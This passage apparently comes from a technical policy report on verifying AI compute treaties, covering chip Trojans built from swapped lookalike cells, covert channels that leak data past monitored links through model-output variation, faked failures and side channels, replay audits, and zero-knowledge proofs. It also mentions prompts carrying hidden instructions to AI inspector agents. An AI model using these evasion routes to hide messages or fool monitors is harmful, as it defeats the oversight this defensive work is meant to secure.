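Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28-nanometre chip had identical patterns, as did one pair each in the 40- and 90-nanometre chips. A sharper picture of the same features wouldn't help with these pairs, because the features match. Many of the most similar pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it.

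Puschner and colleagues had tested a cruder form of sabotage, replacing cells in four chips without choosing lookalikes. Their software missed some of the replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. The new method found every replacement on all four chips and raised fewer false alarms on three of them.

To show what lookalike cells could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys. They didn't manufacture the altered chip. This simple Trojan also has no trigger, so the first forbidden operation that succeeded would reveal it. A better-hidden Trojan would need many more swaps.

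The finding also suggests a defence. Designers can find the lookalike cells in advance and avoid using them, with little increase in size or loss of speed. This would suit a flexHEG guarantee processor, whose designers could choose every cell to make inspection easier.

The study has two limits that matter for rival states, though. The most advanced process it covered was 28 nanometres, whereas the factory that makes Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process labelled 4 nanometres. It also assumes that the finished design is clean and that the attacker can only swap one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues say that against a factory with essentially unlimited freedom to change the chip, "no practical defenses are feasible". A state that must trust a chip from its rival's factory is close to that situation.

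### Combining checks

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) traced the threats from design to manufacture, evaluated the existing countermeasures and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues report that the attacks in the survey include malicious licensed blocks, dopant Trojans and chips swapped inside the package, none of which an update can fix after delivery.

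Ilhan and colleagues nevertheless think that states can build measurable trust in hardware. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. Neutral outside organisations would verify the hardware, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

Layers of checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss a Trojan 20 percent of the time, all three together miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But this calculation no longer applies if a state knows all three checks and designs one Trojan to get past them all. It may also be hard to find an organisation that both the United States and China consider neutral.

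*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how inspection in stages could work for the small control chips in drones. A quick measurement of power use would screen every device, people would examine the few that look unusual, and a still smaller number would go to a laboratory for forensic work. X-ray scans and stripping a chip layer by layer give strong evidence, but they are too slow and costly to use on every device. Ordinary electrical tests are fast but give almost no protection against a careful modification.

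The quick measurement usually requires a chip that inspectors already trust. ASEEC's *Hardware Trojans* explains that inspectors compare the power use, radio emissions or timing of the chip being tested with those of the trusted one. A company may have a trusted chip from an earlier, well-guarded batch, but two rival states would first have to agree that some chip was clean.

Accidental faults make inspection results harder to interpret. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), at least ten times as many defective data-centre chips get past factory tests as the industry's targets allow. If tests miss this many accidental defects, they will probably miss deliberate sabotage more often. When inspectors find a chip that doesn't work as specified, its maker can plausibly blame a manufacturing defect.

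### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear arms control has faced the same mutual distrust for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of the warhead's radiation would also reveal secrets of its design. The proposed solution was an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host worries that the device will store or leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever is in the container.

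American laboratories built several such devices, including CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) at Brookhaven National Laboratory and TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) at Sandia National Laboratories. Both compare the gamma rays from an object with a template recorded from an item that the parties have accepted as genuine, and show whether the two match.

The physics worked well enough, but it was harder to convince two governments that the electronics did only what their designers claimed. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

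Researchers at Princeton later built an information barrier using the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only a few thousand transistors. Inspectors can study such a simple chip in full, and nobody making one in the 1970s could have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection. Other physicists designed measurements that never produce the secret data, so the electronics have much less to leak. The optical splitters in link monitoring follow a similar idea.

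This history is strong evidence that mutual trust in electronics is hard to achieve, but it may exaggerate the difficulty. No treaty ever depended on an information barrier for warheads, so governments never had an urgent reason to pay for a thorough effort. On the other hand, the nuclear devices had an easier job than a guarantee processor, which has to monitor a fast network link and recompute part of a GPU's work, neither of which a 6502 could do.

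### Opening a random sample

Taking apart a random sample of chips works well for detecting fakes that a saboteur swapped in during delivery. Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one finished device in a thousand, which would probably be enough to catch a large batch of fakes.

If the saboteur alters the mask instead, every chip will contain the same Trojan. Inspectors then need to open only one chip if their method can reveal the Trojan. If it can't, for example because the saboteur used lookalike cells, opening another 99 chips won't reveal it. Comparing the chips with each other won't help either, because they all match.

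Inspectors should therefore examine many chips quickly to find exchanged chips, and a few as thoroughly as possible to find a shared flaw. The thorough examinations should use different methods and take place in laboratories that each state controls. A thorough examination destroys the chip, so the inspectors must then show that the chips in the data centre are the same as the one they took apart.

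A saboteur who puts a Trojan in every chip risks being exposed years later, because both states can keep spare chips and examine them again when better microscopes become available. That risk might deter a state, though perhaps not one that expects a quick and decisive advantage.

### Open designs, older factories and joint production

An open design makes the early stages easier to check. The joint design review that Petrie and colleagues propose is a good way to deal with a suspicious licensed block, and they would list any remaining flaws to fix in the next generation. But a review can't cover what the factory does afterwards, and the 2024 *flex HEGs memo* explicitly excluded the security of the assembly chain, including inspection at the factory.

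The results from Dorschel and colleagues only partly support the idea that chips from older factories are easier to inspect. The 28-nanometre chip had by far the most lookalike cells, but the 90-nanometre chip had an identical pair while the newer 65-nanometre chip had none. With only one set of cells from each generation, it's hard to say how much the age of the process matters. Choosing the cells carefully may help more than choosing an older factory.

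If both sides also watch the factory, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, their observers can check who handles the masks and whether the finished wafers stay under guard. They would find it much harder to notice a small change in the chemistry inside a machine, unless they could control the machine's settings and test its output.

Some states might prefer to make the chips at home so that the rival cannot sabotage them in its own factories. An expert interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warns that this does not remove the risk, because foreign governments can place spies in a domestic factory or pressure its staff. A state therefore still has to inspect the chips it makes itself. The same warning applies to joint production and to Cankaya's rule of trusting only home-made chips.

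### AI-assisted checking

AI might greatly reduce the work of reviewing a design. According to the NSF workshop report, checking for errors may take 80 percent of the effort of designing a chip. In the *VeriChat* example, a user who knew nothing about the encryption block found its hidden Trojan by asking an AI assistant questions in plain language. This result is encouraging, but the block was small and its source code was readable.

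Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried a similar approach on one block of Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, which receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. An automated AI workflow identified what an attacker might want to control, proposed a threat and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the block accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission. Thirty reached other parts of the accelerator, and the other went to an unused address.

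The missing check may be harmless if another part of the finished system filters the commands, and nobody suggests that Nvidia left the check out on purpose. The test shows that AI can find a real weakness in a readable design, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find a Trojan whose designer has tried to make it look innocent. Hasan and colleagues insist that engineers back up the AI's findings with simulation and formal proofs, because language models can invent plausible problems.

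AI may also help a saboteur, who could try many versions of a Trojan against the same assistant and plant one that it misses. These tools read source code, so they can't detect a change that the factory makes later. They would be more valuable for mutual trust if they could solve Baker and colleagues' problem of matching a scanned layout to its source code.

### The chips inside the link monitors

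Monitoring a cluster's links reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the monitors still contain hash processors and transceivers (the parts that turn light into bits). If the Prover planted a Trojan in the Verifier's hash processor, the device could record harmless traffic in place of the real traffic. The Prover could easily activate the Trojan, because it controls the traffic through the device and could include the trigger in an ordinary-looking message.

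Cross-checks between the parties protect the Prover better than the Verifier here. The Verifier never receives the readable traffic, so it can't recompute the hashes from outside as the Prover can. It has to rely on its own device or on several devices that are unlikely to share a flaw.

Using several devices helps only if their hardware differs. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a design in which a small trusted component divides a program among many untrusted processors. Its security depends on the processors being physically different. The prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA, which was enough to demonstrate the architecture, but a Trojan in the FPGA could have affected all 30. Network taps from three suppliers would have the same weakness if they all contained the same transceiver chip.

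The Verifier still has a much easier task than two states that must agree on one chip. It can buy parts through several channels without telling the Prover which ones it will use, choose among them at random and replace them later. It only has to satisfy its own experts, whereas with a shared guarantee processor, both states know the design and each has to accept the other's part in making it. This difference is the best argument for starting with link monitoring.

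Cankaya and colleagues still see value in trying to build better chips, accepting that open designs and supply chains could establish mutual trust in some components and would add another layer of defence, although their gateway doesn't depend on this. The two lines of research are also connected through a new Oxford group, of which Ilhan, Petrie and Cankaya are all affiliates. The group expected to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*.

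## How much undeclared work could pass a monitored link

Even if the chips in the link monitors are clean and the monitors work exactly as planned, a cluster could still send out some information that no declared job explains, because honest traffic varies a little and the variations can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. The case for monitored links therefore depends on how big the remaining leaks are and what a state could do with them.

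Their estimates assume a Prover that controls everything inside the cluster. The times in this table follow from their rates:

| Source of the leak | Estimated size | Time to send a 1-terabyte model | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | Up to 19 bits per 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, before any defence | About 130 years | A fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets | Larger, but without a figure | Unknown | A fixed order of connections |
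| Faked failures | About 1 kilobit a day | About 22 million years | Checks on the failure rate, plus artificial failures |
| Variation in the model's answers | About 0.1 bit per token | About 2.3 days for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs | A more exact replay |

### Packets and failures

In 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. A sender who can choose how many packets to send can convey log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, in each 10-millisecond interval. The order of the packets can convey far more. Just ten packets have 3.6 million possible orders, enough to convey almost 22 bits.

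The gateway's warden removes most of this freedom by sending packets on a fixed schedule. The Prover can still decide when connections open and close. Cankaya and colleagues expect the remaining leak to be much smaller, but they haven't measured it.

The estimate for failures starts from Meta's experience with Llama 3, which had about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 a day. If each failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where it stops can convey at most 13 bits, for a total of a little over a kilobit a day. An unusually high failure rate would show up in the records. If a kilobit a day is still too much, the warden could interrupt some answers itself, so that an outsider can't tell which interruptions came from the cluster.

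### Forty megabits per second

Variation in the model's answers is by far the largest leak. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a 1-terabyte model would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to leak. If a better replay reduced the leak to 0.001 bit per token, it would take about 231 days.

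This is a worst case because it assumes that every GPU runs at full speed day and night, and that the Prover controls every answer and uses all the room the check leaves. A real service has quiet hours, and many of its GPUs do other work.

In Rinberg and colleagues' example, the leak per token is nearly the same, but a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to get out. They assume the cluster produces a terabyte of text a day, of which 0.5 percent, or 5 gigabytes, could carry hidden data. The 200,000 GPUs in the gateway estimate would leak 432 gigabytes a day because they produce much more text. A treaty therefore needs both a limit on the leak per token and a way for the two sides to know how many tokens leave the cluster.

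### Why a replay differs in the last digits

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The software derives the random choice from a starting number called a seed, so a Verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

The probabilities are harder to repeat exactly. GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first and then added 8 to 1,000, it would round 1,008 to 1,010.

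A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the split depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. Different splits produce tiny rounding differences, which usually have no visible effect. But when the random draw falls close to the border between two tokens, such a difference can change which one appears. The Verifier then can't tell whether rounding produced the token or the Prover chose it.

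Rinberg and colleagues, in a 2025 paper revised in 2026, measured how much room this leaves for a hidden message. Their check works like this:

1. A trusted server logs each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate server picks some answers at random and runs each one through the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating it again.
3. For every position in the answer, it estimates which tokens an honest run could have produced, allowing for small numerical differences.
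4. If only one token was possible, the position can't carry a message. If two were possible, it can carry at most one bit.

The test used 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens, and four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. Rounding could change the choice for only about 2 percent of tokens. For the largest model, a checked answer could carry less than 0.5 percent as much information as an unchecked one. A free choice among that model's 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits, so a checked answer could carry less than 0.1 bit per token.

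This figure is an upper limit for the answers they tested, and they expect real leaks to be much smaller. The limit could be too low for other answers, since a determined attacker might find prompts with more of these uncertain points. Their abstract says the check wrongly flags honest output less than 1 percent of the time, while the body gives 0.01 percent, the figure Cankaya and colleagues use.

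The scoring method comes from DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed at the same time. It estimates the probability that an honest replay with a little numerical noise would pick the same token. Rinberg and colleagues report that, within 300 tokens, DiFR could detect almost perfectly when a provider had secretly replaced a model with a more compressed version. A variant that also compares fingerprints of the model's intermediate results needed two tokens.

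DiFR is therefore very good at detecting the wrong model. It is less useful against a Prover that runs the right model and makes only choices that rounding could explain. By the measure used in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a leak of 0.1 bit per token means the replay gives each token a probability of about 93 percent. Reducing the leak to 0.001 bit per token would require a probability of 99.93 percent.

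### Making the replay exact

One remedy is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order every time. This requires special kernels, the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size, but they reduced output by about 20 percent. DeepSeek claims that similar kernels for its V4 model slow it down very little.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most operators don't need special kernels. In tests with unmodified popular inference software, repeating a job under the same conditions always gave results that were identical to the last bit, including across different cards of the same GPU model. The number of other requests in the batch could affect an answer, but their content never did.

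The exceptions were a few kernels for compressed models, in which many processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run, so nobody can reproduce it. For one model, he solved the problem by switching to another kernel.

To make a later replay exact, the Prover would have to record:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- how the model was divided among GPUs
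- the versions of all software and kernels
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the extra work is about one number per step. The Verifier also needs the seed and the other settings used to pick tokens.

Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding decision of a GPU. For one of the two main parts of each layer of a model with 4 billion weights, it matched four types of Nvidia GPU exactly. For the other part, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared for a text of 4,000 tokens. A Verifier could use such a program to check a rival's GPUs without owning or trusting one. The Verifier would check whether two strings of bits match instead of judging how probable a result is.

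*EigenAI* (2026) also requires outputs to match bit for bit. It describes a system that settles disputes over AI outputs by rerunning the computation, and argues that nobody could tell honest disagreement from dishonesty if even one difference were unexplained.

If the replay is exact and the Prover can't choose the seed, an audited answer can't hide a message. The Prover could still hide messages in false answers and hope the Verifier never audits them. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is false and the Verifier replays 32,000 answers a day. The Verifier has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false answer on the first day, and less than a one in a billion chance of missing them all for a week. At that rate, even if every token in the false answers carried the full 17 bits, the cluster in the worked example would need about 136 days to send a terabyte.

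Nobody has yet shown this for a frontier service. Most frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya's program doesn't cover them, though he found that repeated runs of several such models matched. He tested only inference on Nvidia GPUs. Training often adds numbers in no fixed order, although developers can replace these operations and, he says, frontier labs already prefer to.

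Cankaya and colleagues also suggest hiding the rounding differences under random noise. The cluster would send the warden the scores for about 50 likely tokens, and the warden would add a little noise to the scores and choose a token. They estimate this would take only microseconds per token. But the warden would then take part in writing every answer, which is a much bigger job than rewriting packet headers.

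### Radio, sound and power lines

All these figures assume that nothing leaves the cluster except through the monitored link. In principle, hardware can also send signals by radio, as sound through air, metal or cooling water, or as small electrical changes on a power line. Researchers have reached rates from about one kilobit per second to many megabits per second in experiments where nobody tried to block the signal.

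The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) recommends tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, moving a model with 70 billion one-byte weights in or out would take more than three years. Eliminating the leak entirely would require far more expensive shielding.

The calculation behind this rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data through noise:

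rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

The Verifier can reduce the rate by weakening the signal or adding noise. For example, to limit a radio band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI proposes doing this with metal enclosures and jammers. Sensors would monitor for unexpected signals, and inspectors would look for transmitters that don't belong in a server.

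Power lines are harder to filter because the filter has to let the power through, and commercial filters also let some low-frequency signals pass. MIRI would mask these signals with noise too.

The proposal is physically plausible, but it is based on three weeks of reading, and nobody has built a prototype. The limit is meant for a single rack or group of racks, so leaks could add up across a cluster. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 350 groups of the size MIRI uses as its example. If every group leaked one kilobit per second and all the signals got out of the building, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 days, compared with 250 years for a single group.

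### What a small leak could be worth

These limits make it slow to smuggle out a large model, but they don't restrict what the cluster computes, and the result of an undeclared computation may be short. For example, a description of a flaw in a rival's software might fit on a page of 3,000 characters. Sending that page would take 24 seconds at one kilobit per second, and less than a month even through faked failures.

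MIRI calls a few kilobits per second useless for the most common way of training one model across several sites, which is convincing because the chips would have to exchange far more data than that. It also calls this rate "borderline useless" for secret inference spread over several places. That holds for a service with many customers, but it is too optimistic when the inference is for a few difficult questions. One kilobit per second can carry about 59 tokens per second, or five million a day, roughly the length of forty novels. A reasoning model may also generate thousands of reasoning tokens before a one-line answer, and only the answer has to cross the link.

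In his system overview, Cankaya leaves open what secret use of AI hardware a given leak would allow, and how much of that use would matter. The answer may depend on the treaty's purpose. A treaty meant to stop rivals from exporting secretly trained models could still work despite a leak that would ruin a treaty against AI-assisted hacking.

The gateway also lets in any instructions hidden in prompts. Cankaya and colleagues mention a warden that would reword prompts and alter images while keeping their meaning. This might disrupt hidden instructions, but it could also make the service worse, and they leave the idea for later research. For now, an auditor can only search the records afterwards for suspicious prompts.

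### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning poses a related difficulty. In this form of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can take up most of the computing. The attempts and scores can all stay inside the cluster, so the gateway has nothing to replay.

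Reinforcement learning weakens the idea of recognising training by heavy traffic between chips. Suppose nine-tenths of a run's computing goes into producing attempts at problems. The GPUs doing this work can each take different problems, and they don't need to exchange corrections to the weights between updates. MIRI also warns that an owner can train with much less communication than usual, with a moderate loss of performance. Proofs that a data centre's work is compartmentalized may still rule out the largest conventional runs, but they would have to account for weights that change only occasionally. Cankaya lists reinforcement learning as an open question and doesn't say how a Verifier would recognise it.

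### Checking memory and accounting for the chips' time

The gateway can't determine what happens inside, so its designers want other checks there. One is the memory challenge, the timed test that confirms random data have replaced everything in a machine's memory. The Verifier can also use it to confirm that a declared model is present, by asking for pieces of the model instead of the random data.

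The timing differences are small but measurable in principle. According to Cankaya, a read from a server's own working memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while a request to another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. With specially tuned equipment, random variation in the measurements could stay below about 200 nanoseconds. However, most earlier experiments needed a measuring device very close to the memory.

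Regular erasure works well with a low limit on leaks. If leaks are limited to 5 kilobits per second, a Prover could bring in about 380 megabytes between weekly erasures, around half a percent of the 70-billion-weight model in MIRI's example. The monitored link is fast enough to bring in the whole model, but the gateway would record the transfer. Erasure doesn't help against a job that starts and finishes between erasures, or against storage the Verifier doesn't know about.

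The other check is resource accounting, which compares the declared jobs' computation, memory use and memory traffic with the hardware's capacity. Exact replay would make this comparison more reliable. Rounding differences depend on the batch size and the software, so they can show that a GPU handled more requests than its owner declared, or ran different code.

Kernels that give the same result for every batch size make answers easier to replay, but they also remove the evidence of extra requests. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels whose results depend on batch size, so that the Verifier can check the batch size.

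Accounting would have to be very precise. If it explained only 95 percent of the capacity of 200,000 GPUs, the unexplained 5 percent would equal 10,000 GPUs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and pass 10²⁶ within a year. A busy data centre could easily lose 5 percent to repairs, waiting and uneven demand. In his overview, Cankaya says others are working on resource accounting but cites no published results, so nobody can yet say whether a Verifier could get the error below 5 percent.

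## Whether the recorded traffic can be audited without revealing secrets

Nobody can tell from a hash alone whether a job was permitted, so someone has to examine the data behind some of the hashes to check compliance. Those data include the model weights and customer messages that the Prover most wants to protect. With link monitoring, the parties therefore need to trust the accelerators less but the audit more.

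### One audit from start to finish

Take the earlier example of a hash that covers one chatbot answer and the beginning of the next. In the design by Cankaya, an audit of that hash would go roughly like this:

1. The Verifier picks the hash at random and sends it into the building over a one-way link.
2. The Prover looks up what went into the hash. It supplies both prompts, both answers and the settings needed for an exact replay, such as the batch size.
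3. In a closed environment, each party's computer rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the result differs from the recorded hash, the Prover has failed the audit.
4. Each computer runs the declared model on the prompts and compares the output with the recorded answers.
5. Software checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answers served a forbidden purpose.
6. The computers compare their verdicts.
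7. If the verdicts agree, a short result leaves the environment, and both parties receive the same copy. If nothing is wrong, it contains only the hash that the Verifier asked about.

The second step relies on the index that Cankaya and colleagues want the Prover to keep. The Prover can also give the Verifier rough labels in advance, for example that some hashes belong to answers and others to a file download. These labels help the Verifier choose what to audit, and it doesn't have to trust them because an audit can check them.

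Two slightly different models can sometimes give the same answer, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of some of the model's intermediate results to tell them apart. He also notes that much frontend traffic is neither prompts nor answers, and leaves open how much of it operators could make reproducible. Login sessions are clearly difficult to reproduce because people don't type the same thing each time.

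Auditors can check training in pieces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. An auditor then reruns one segment, starting from one saved version of the weights, and checks whether it produces the next. If a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves the weights every 100 steps, rerunning one segment takes 0.1 percent of the computation of the whole run.

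### Whose computer, whose walls

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three arrangements for the replay. Each requires a different kind of trust:

| Arrangement | What the Prover must trust | What the Verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The Prover's computer in an enclosure the Verifier controls | The enclosure has no hidden sensors | The computer runs the declared program and gets no help from outside |
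| The Verifier's computer in an enclosure the Prover controls | The enclosure lets out nothing but the verdict | The Prover has not tampered with the computer |
| A zero-knowledge proof from the Prover | The mathematics and software hide the data | The mathematics and software expose false claims, and the recorded hashes are genuine |

If the Prover supplies the computer, the Prover could store the recorded answer inside and have the computer print it without running the model. The Verifier could make this harder by sealing the computer before choosing a record, then using its own small device to hash everything the Prover loads afterwards.

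If the Verifier supplies the audit computer, the Verifier knows what program ran, but a rival's machine then handles the Prover's secrets. Cankaya would tolerate a leak of some kilobits per second from the Prover's cluster, but warns that even a few bits leaked from the audit to the Verifier could matter. The audit machines might fill only three server racks, though, so the Prover could guard them much more strictly than a whole data centre.

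### Three machines and a withheld answer

Cankaya's preferred plan puts at least three small clusters in the Prover's data centre and cuts them off from all outside networks. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier another, and a third party the last. The clusters have different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Optical splitters give every cluster the same inputs, and no result leaves unless the outputs match. If the Verifier's cluster output a line of stolen code, the others would not produce the same line, so the result would stay inside.

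All the clusters have to agree, unlike in the majority vote that Petrie and Aarne suggest for guarantee processors. The third party therefore can't decide the outcome by siding with one state, but any cluster can block a result.

Replaying a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore has each party split the work between a small device it trusts, the instructor, and an untrusted accelerator, the executor. The instructor gives the executor the model, the prompt and the settings, but not the answer the Prover recorded. The executor computes its own answer, and the instructor compares it with the recorded one.

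Suppose the Prover's cluster hid a message by changing three words of an answer. A corrupt executor that knew the recorded answer could return it. Without the recorded answer, the executor doesn't know which three words to change, so its best chance of passing is to do the computation correctly, which exposes the message.

This check would not detect a hardware Trojan shared by the cluster and the executor. If the Trojan changed certain words whenever a prompt contained a trigger, both machines would give the same false answer. Using executors from different manufacturers would reduce this risk, and their outputs could still match the cluster's exactly if their software imitated its rounding.

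The closest precedent is TrustGuard, in which a small sentry chip checks an untrusted processor. The sentry can be small because it repeats only the arithmetic and uses cryptographic checks to detect altered or outdated data in memory, while the processor still does most of the complicated work, such as scheduling instructions and managing memory. Cankaya would replace the single sentry with a separate device for each party. He has not yet worked out how to supply the audit machines with power, data and instructions without creating a new vulnerability.

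### A data centre run by both sides

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes examining the data at a separate, neutral data centre that the states would build, maintain and guard together. Neither state would have access to the data inside. The Prover would supply the data behind its commitments, the Verifier would supply tests, and only the results would leave the site.

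*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the idea to an earlier proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested using a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

The commitments could come from new devices in the network or from the trusted execution environments in existing chips. These environments offer limited protection against physical attacks, and they are usually impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers.

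One shared site would be easier to guard than an audit room in every data centre. Cankaya agrees that more rooms create more places where secrets could leak. But a shared site would require the Prover to send its data out of the building, which his design forbids even if the data is encrypted. It would also hold many secrets in one place, making it an obvious target for spies.

The states would also need to trust the chips in the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for the centre among the research still to do. The best design might be to put Cankaya's three clusters inside it, since they don't require the states to trust the same chip.

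### Judging what a job was for

A replay can show that an approved model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer was part of a fraud. Detecting fraud takes judgement, and people can't read millions of records a day. Cankaya suggests inspector agents, AI systems that read the records and give a verdict. One early demonstration used a version of Anthropic's Claude to distinguish training from inference based on a chip's power use, temperature and other readings. Judging the purpose of a conversation is harder, and a Prover might hide instructions to the inspector in a recorded prompt.

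Both sides can keep the records and re-examine them later with better software, so a cheater has to fool future inspectors as well as today's.

Verdicts can also leak secrets. In *Agentic Witnessing*, another project that Cankaya cites, an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits, but a Verifier who asks 1,000 questions about the same file could learn up to 2,000 bits. The parties therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

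The Verifier may want to keep its tests secret so that the Prover can't prepare for them. The Prover would then have to run a rival's secret program on its own secrets. Harack and colleagues call for research into ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, though they accept that such methods may never be perfect.

### How many records to check

Let *p* be the share of records that are false. A randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independently chosen records are all honest with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

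*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 300 samples are all clean, the Verifier can exclude a rate of false records above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because at that rate it would very probably have found one. With 3,000 clean samples, it can exclude a rate above 0.1 percent. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of samples. It doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 samples are as informative for a billion records as for a million.

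The rule holds only if the Prover commits to the records before it can know which ones the Verifier will choose. The records must also cover every job, because the Verifier cannot sample a job that left no record. Finally, the audit must detect every false record it examines. If it detects only half of them, 300 clean samples rule out only a rate of false records above about 2 percent.

The rule also gives every record equal weight. In an example by Cankaya, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the Verifier checks about 11,000 of those requests and finds none that were forbidden, it can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the total were forbidden. But the day's traffic could still include almost 4.8 million forbidden requests. If only one request that day asked for help with a biological weapon, the chance that the sample included it would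 be about one in 1.6 million.

Random sampling is therefore good at finding violations that take many jobs, such as a large undeclared training run, but very unlikely to catch a single dangerous conversation. To find those conversations, the Verifier would need to screen every record automatically, using little compute, and then fully audit the suspicious ones. It could also sample records in proportion to the computing they used, so that a week of training is more likely to be checked than one short answer.

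### Proofs that keep the data hidden

With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, it could prove that a particular committed model produced a particular committed answer. The Verifier's machines would never handle the readable data, so the closed environment would be unnecessary.

Xia, Xu and Wang explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The Prover writes the computation as a long list of equations and commits to all the values in them, including the model's intermediate results. Most of a model's work is very long sums, which the two parties can check with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the Verifier sends a random number, and the Prover's reply reduces the problem to a sum half as long, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A Prover that began with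 a false total would almost certainly fail, because it can't predict the random numbers. For operations that are hard to write as sums, the Prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table of correct pairs.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. This is partly because proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, often with 256-bit numbers, while AI chips work with 8 or 16 bits, and partly because the Prover has to process every intermediate value. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

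The developers of the main systems report these speeds:

| System | What it proves | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
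| DeepProve | A whole answer from a model with 124 million weights | Up to 174 tokens per minute on a server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Answers from Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly because the systems differ in security, hardware and precision. Still, the Attestable result, which comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed, would be a big advance. Its reported speed per token is about 20 times that of zkLLM, for a model more than twice as large, though on a newer GPU.

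In their tests, Xia and colleagues found that the most demanding part of a proof depended on the system and the length of the text, so a chip that speeds up only one part may bring little benefit. Memory was also an obstacle, since a fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU, though it finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

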